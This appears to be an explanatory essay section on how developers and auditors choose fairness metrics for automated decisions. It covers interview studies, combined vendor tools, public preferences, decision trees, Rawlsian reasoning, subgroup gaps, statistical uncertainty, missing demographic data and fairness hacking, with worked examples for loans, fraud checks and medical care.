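The law leaves most developers free to choose a fairness metric, and many of them never choose one. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with experience of AI projects across 23 countries. Only three used explicit fairness metrics, such as equalised odds, while eleven relied on ordinary performance measures, such as overall accuracy. One participant said that a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

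Accuracy can't show whether a system wrongly refuses one group more often than another. The loan system from the first section and its alternative are equally accurate, but only the alternative refuses good borrowers in group A twice as often as those in group B.

In interviews with 26 people, some said that their teams disagreed about what fairness meant or had no clear way to measure it. Most put performance, deadlines or clients' requests first, and one called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". The interviews suggest that having no metric may be a bigger problem than having the wrong one, although 26 interviews can't show how common these attitudes are.

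*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues, Holstein's team found that researchers concentrated on metrics and adjusting models, while practitioners cared more about collecting data and about auditing systems when they knew little about people's demographics.

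### Habits and defaults

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, review how experts usually choose a fairness metric. Researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, but nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness use only one. Experts tend to pick metrics that are well known and easy to calculate, and sometimes reuse whatever their organisation used last time. They often apply the same metric to every characteristic they check. They commonly use the four-fifths ratio or a difference of 10 percentage points as the largest acceptable gap.

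A metric's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* counted how many of the studies it reviewed used each metric. The most common were the average odds difference and related metrics, used in 26 studies, followed by the difference in selection rates (25) and the difference in true positive rates (24). Only two studies used counterfactual fairness.

The average odds difference is the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. In its usual form it keeps the plus and minus signs, so the two gaps can cancel. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender makes the right decision about 90% of group A but only 60% of group B:

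| | Group A | Group B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Average odds difference | | | 0 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap is zero on the two most popular metrics, although the lender refuses four times as many good borrowers in B as in A.

### Parts from different vendors

Employers often assemble hiring software from several vendors' products. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe a system in which one vendor's CV reader ignores protected characteristics, another's ranking software equalises selection rates, and the employer's threshold satisfies the four-fifths rule. They argue that each part can look compliant while the whole system discriminates. They draw on research literature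 and law, not measurements of real systems, but the arithmetic supports their argument.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for a job, and 600 in A and 400 in B are qualified. A screening tool satisfies equalised odds by passing 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in each group. A ranking tool then selects the best half of the people it receives from each group, and it ranks them perfectly:

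| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The screening tool passes | 560, of whom 480 are qualified | 440, of whom 320 are qualified |
| The ranking tool selects | 280, all qualified | 220, all qualified |
| Overall selection rate | 28% | 22% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 280/600 = 47% | 220/400 = 55% |

The combined system satisfies neither vendor's metric. Group B has a lower selection rate, and group A has a lower true positive rate. Using the same metric throughout doesn't solve the problem. If two tools in sequence each have an impact ratio of 0.85, the whole system's ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

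Sharma and Molamohammadi want vendors to disclose which metric they tune for and auditors to test the whole system. An employer can do part of this testing without a vendor's help, because calculating overall selection rates requires only a list of applicants, their groups and the final decisions. But job platforms may hold the applicant data and have no duty to share it.

### What people without AI training choose

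Luo and colleagues also asked 30 members of the public without AI training to make the choices that experts usually make. Participants were shown a model that classified applicants in a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of almost two hours, they chose which characteristics to check for unfairness, matched each to a metric and stated the largest gap they would accept. The analysis covers 26 of them. The other four judged the model by whether it used suitable information about people's ability to repay, not by its results.

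| | Participants | Usual expert practice |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics checked | Six on average, including having a telephone and the number of dependants | Age, gender and sometimes foreign worker status |
| Metrics | 20 of the 26 used more than one; nobody chose equal selection rates | Often one for everything, with equal selection rates among the most common |
| Largest acceptable gap | Averages of about 3% to 6% for the most common choices | 10 points, or a ratio of 0.8 |

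Fifteen participants wanted to check for unfairness towards people without a telephone. Some thought that having one did not help predict whether a person would repay.

Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often. It accounted for 31 of their 128 pairings of a characteristic with a metric. The study's version of this metric changes only one entry in a person's file, so it misses proxies, as do the name-swap tests described earlier. Participants may therefore have expected more protection than the metric gives.

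Their strict limits would also be hard to check on the 200 test cases they saw. If those cases covered 60 women and 140 men, and the model approved about 70% of each group in the long run, the approval rates would still differ by more than 10 points by chance about one time in six.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 people write their own fairness criteria for the same kind of credit decision. Participants first explained fairness in their own words, and then software or a researcher helped them turn the idea into something measurable. One participant's formula was the approval rate among foreign workers with good credit who had paid late in the past. Some criteria concerned the process instead of the results.

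Both studies were small and most participants were young, so the results can't be generalized to the public as a whole. The researchers also asked what seemed fair, not how a metric would later affect borrowers. Still, participants identified which differences between applicants strike people as irrelevant, which no formula can do. A lender could act on the telephone complaint by testing whether its predictions get worse without that information.

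### Decision trees

Several researchers have published decision trees that lead developers to a metric through a series of questions. The first question in the Aequitas toolkit's tree is whether the developer cares about whom the system selects or about its errors. Developers who choose errors then say whether the system punishes people or helps them. A diagram by Karima Makhlouf and co-authors also has questions about the data, including whether reliable outcome labels exist and whether base rates are equal. The Fairness Compass, by Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki, starts with the question of whether there is a policy of supporting an underprivileged group.

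Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies the Fairness Compass decision tree to a bank twice. If the bank has a policy of supporting a disadvantaged group and wants proportional representation, the tree recommends equal selection rates. If it has no such policy, trusts its repayment records and worries most about loans that people can't repay, the tree recommends equal false positive rates. The loan system from the first section has exactly equal false positive rates but unequal selection rates.

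Two people who disagree about a bank's duties will answer the tree's first question differently, so the tree doesn't settle their disagreement about lending. It is still useful if the bank publishes its answers, because a critic can then identify which one they reject.

The trees also require simple answers even when the true answer is mixed. For example, a lender has outcome labels only for the people it approved. A developer can also answer correctly and still get a poor result. Because extra medical care helps people, a hospital using the Aequitas tree would compare false negatives. But if its label were medical spending, the hospital would still overlook sick patients whose care had cost little.

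### A method based on welfare

Buijsman wants developers to have moral reasons for their choice of metric, and draws those reasons from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that positions in society should be open to everyone on fair terms, and that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. For access to jobs and education, Buijsman recommends equal selection rates, overall or within strata. For other decisions, he recommends that developers find the error that most affects people's welfare and choose a metric based on it. He accepts a loss of accuracy only if the worst-off gain overall.

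For lung cancer diagnosis, Buijsman expects a missed cancer to do more harm than a false alarm, as long as doctors run further tests before treatment. That favours comparing false negative rates. For loans, he thinks the worst error is granting a loan that the borrower can't repay, which favours comparing false positive rates.

Buijsman applies the method to a study of US mortgage applications in which researchers nearly closed the gap in approval rates. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000. Total lending to them rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the false positive rate for all applicants rose by 362%, and Buijsman thinks the extra debt may have left Black applicants worse off overall. That conclusion is uncertain because the study may have used public mortgage records, which show approvals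 but not repayments. If so, its "false positives" were not necessarily defaults.

Buijsman's argument also doesn't fully support his metric. If unaffordable loans do the most harm, a lender should make fewer of them, but equal false positive rates don't require this. The loan system would still satisfy the metric if it approved 40% of bad risks in both groups instead of 20%, even though defaults would double from 200 to 400. A limit on the share of borrowers who default would fit the argument better.

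People who accept Rawls's theory can disagree about how to apply it. Buijsman acknowledges that health care might belong with jobs and education, since people need health to take up opportunities. He also considers whether the worst-off patients are the sickest or the poorest, and chooses the poorest. Even so, one advantage of his method over a decision tree is that developers must estimate what happens to people, so new evidence can change the answer.

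### Groups, comparisons and tolerated gaps

After choosing a metric, a developer still has to decide which groups to compare. Checking race and sex separately can miss a gap between combinations of the two:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants approved | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |

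Approval rates can be equal by race and by sex even when Black women are only two-thirds as likely as Black men to be approved. Researchers call this problem fairness gerrymandering.

Reducing a gap between two broad groups can also harm a smaller group within them. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested this on US census data, looking at cases where an adjustment reduced a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point. When the adjustment used separate thresholds chosen to satisfy equalised odds, results at the level of race and sex combined got worse in 94% of these cases.

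The baseline for that figure is 55%, the share of cases in which retraining an unadjusted model on a different random sample produced the same pattern. The adjustment also lowered accuracy by about 13 points overall and for the worst-served combination, so Tomar describes the harm as levelling down. Only 1.7% of the threshold adjustments that reduced a gap kept accuracy within one point of the original model's, and among these the rate of harm was not clearly above 55%.

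The ratio of selection rates also depends on the reference group. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 600 White applicants, 135 of 300 Black applicants and eight of ten applicants from a third group. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.9 relative to White applicants and 0.56 relative to the third group. The second figure depends on a group of only ten people, so an auditor should set a minimum size for the reference group in advance.

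The largest acceptable gap between groups should depend on how it affects people. If a lending model's true positive rates are 80% for one group and 75% for another, good borrowers face a 20% risk of refusal in the first group and 25% in the second. If a fraud check's false positive rates are 5% and 10%, honest claimants in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged. Both gaps are five percentage points, so a single limit for every metric would treat them alike.

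### A gap that chance could explain

Smaller groups make unfairness easier to locate but harder to measure. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 good borrowers in its largest group and 28 of 40 among Black women under 30. The true positive rates are 80% and 70%. A 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true gap in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, is roughly

10 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3/40) = 10 ± 14 percentage points

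The true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 points in these women's favour to 24 points against them, so the lender can't tell whether it treats them fairly.

With only 40 people, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 22 points at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap, it would need about 190 good borrowers in the smaller group. Ferrara recommends working out the smallest detectable gap for each group and using Bayesian methods for small groups, where ordinary significance tests are unreliable. A lender could also combine several years of decisions if its model hadn't changed much.

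### Missing demographic data

Auditors often don't know everyone's group, and the people with missing data may differ from the rest. Suppose that in the loan example, everyone in B who gets a loan states their group in the loan paperwork, but only half of those refused state theirs. The auditor sees 440 approvals and 280 refusals in B, an approval rate of 61% instead of 44%. If the data for A are complete, B seems to do better than A, whose rate is 56%.

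New York City's rules for hiring audits make this problem hard to correct. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors may not use inferred race or sex, so they leave out anyone who didn't report it. They may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors do so on the grounds that such groups are too small for meaningful statistics. But that depends on the number of people in the group, not its percentage of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applications, a group of 1,900 people falls below the limit but is easily large enough to measure, whereas a group that makes up 10% of 200 applications has only 20 people.

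*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed the audits that employers published under this law. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, it covered 116 audits and found widespread under-reporting, partly because of missing demographic data.

Tomar found that hiding group data changed which adjustment an audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete data changed it in 54%. This doesn't show that missing data is harmless, because he hid the data only from the methods that adjusted the model and still used it to measure the gaps, which most auditors can't do. Auditors can at least publish how many people of unknown group the system selected and rejected. In the loan example, those figures would show that everyone of unknown group was refused.

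### Choosing after seeing the results

A developer who tries many metrics, groups and settings can usually find a combination that looks fair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The developer can try one metric on different groups, or keep the same groups and search for a metric that makes the system look fair.

They demonstrate both on a US survey of medical spending. They trained a model to predict how much health care people use, then compared its results across 134 yes-or-no characteristics. Even if the model had no real bias, about seven of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. For race, the gap in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, the interval widened to between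 −9.3 and 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant.

The right interval depends on what the auditor planned. An auditor who searched all 134 characteristics and reported race because it stood out needs the correction, but one who set out to test only race doesn't. A company could exploit this by adding 133 irrelevant characteristics to its audit to make a real racial gap look like chance.

Searching through metrics for a favourable result is even easier. In the same data, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against White people and eight indicated bias against Black people. Statistical corrections don't help, because the metrics measure different things. The lender in the loan example could truthfully publish its zero gap on equalised odds without mentioning its impact ratio of 0.79.

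Searching through many models can create a related problem, which Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall call "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking. A firm that builds many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap may pick one that did well by luck, even if the firm doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 12 percentage points in selection rates, and chance typically moves each measured gap by 2.2 points, as it would with 1,000 people in each group. If these errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 6.5 points. Models tested on the same people make overlapping errors, so the effect is usually smaller. The firm can avoid it by measuring the chosen model again on new data.

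Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing groups and metrics before the analysis, justifying the choice and reporting confidence intervals. In the longer term, they want researchers to register their plans before seeing the data. They are less sure about publishing every metric, because the results may contradict each other, although a full list can also expose what a developer chose to ignore. A good compromise is to name one main metric in advance and then publish the four counts from the loan table for each group, so that anyone can calculate the other metrics.

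Tomar adds that an audit report should list every method the auditor considered and the rule for choosing between them. It should also state which subgroup did worst and how often that changed when the auditor repeated the analysis.

A developer who fixes the metric beforehand can still pick one that the system is almost certain to pass. A lender can commit to calibration at little risk if it knows that ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, so it should publish its reasons along with its choice. Developers can also leave a group out of a fixed plan, as Amsterdam left out parents, so auditors should be free to add comparisons later if they label them as additions.

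### The same questions in three cases

The table below applies the same questions to loans, fraud checks on benefit claims, and extra care for patients with serious health problems. The last row gives the comparison that seems most suitable for each, based on the answers.

| | Loans | Fraud checks | Extra medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is selection a benefit or a burden? | A benefit to people who can repay | A burden | A benefit, with limited places |
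| What does each error cost? | A good borrower goes without a loan, or a borrower defaults | An honest person faces an investigation, or the public loses money | A sick patient goes without help, or a healthier one takes the place |
| Can the developer trust the label? | Partly, but only for people who got loans | Partly, since it reflects whom staff investigated and how they judged | Not if spending stands in for illness |
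| Why might base rates differ? | Unequal incomes or past exclusion from credit | Real differences, confusing rules or uneven investigation | Real differences in illness, often with unjust causes |
| What does the law limit? | Separate thresholds by race or sex | Separate thresholds, and unequal flagging without justification | Choosing patients by race |
| What happens to people later? | Repaying improves a credit record and defaulting damages it | Stress, delay and perhaps lost benefits | Better or worse health |
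| **Main comparison** | True positive rates, with a limit on defaults | False positive rates | Illness among patients with the same score |

The metrics for loans and fraud checks differ because being selected helps a good borrower but harms an honest claimant. In the medical case, the label is a more urgent problem than the choice of metric.

The lender would have to estimate true positive rates by lending to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, and it should monitor selection rates in the meantime. If group B's base rate is lower because banks used to exclude its members, reasonable people will still disagree about whether the lender should accept extra cost to approve more of them or leave it to the government to remedy past injustice.

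A benefits office can more easily measure its main metric, because when fraud is rare, the share of each group that it wrongly flags is a good substitute. Measuring the fraud the system misses is harder. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, checking 1,000 claims at random would put about 970 honest people under investigation to find about 30 cases.

People can agree that false positive rates are the right comparison for fraud checks and still disagree about the system. An office that wrongly flags 20% of honest people in every group has no gap in false positive rates, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks the screening is excessive. Others will raise the infra-marginality objection that, if fraud rates differ between groups, equalizing false positive rates may require the office to ignore some claims from one group that are more suspicious than claims it investigates from another.

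The hospital should first replace spending with a measure of health, then check whether patients with the same score are equally ill in each group. It must also decide whether to prioritise the sickest patients or prevent the most hospital stays, since both aims are defensible. Suppose extra care would reduce one patient's risk of a hospital stay from 50% to 48%, and a less sick patient's risk from 30% to 20%. The hospital would choose the first patient under the first aim and the second patient under the other. If one racial group is sicker but gains less from the programme because its members live far from the clinic, the two aims lead to different labels and different patients. The hospital could reduce this conflict by sending nurses to patients' homes, but not by adjusting the model.
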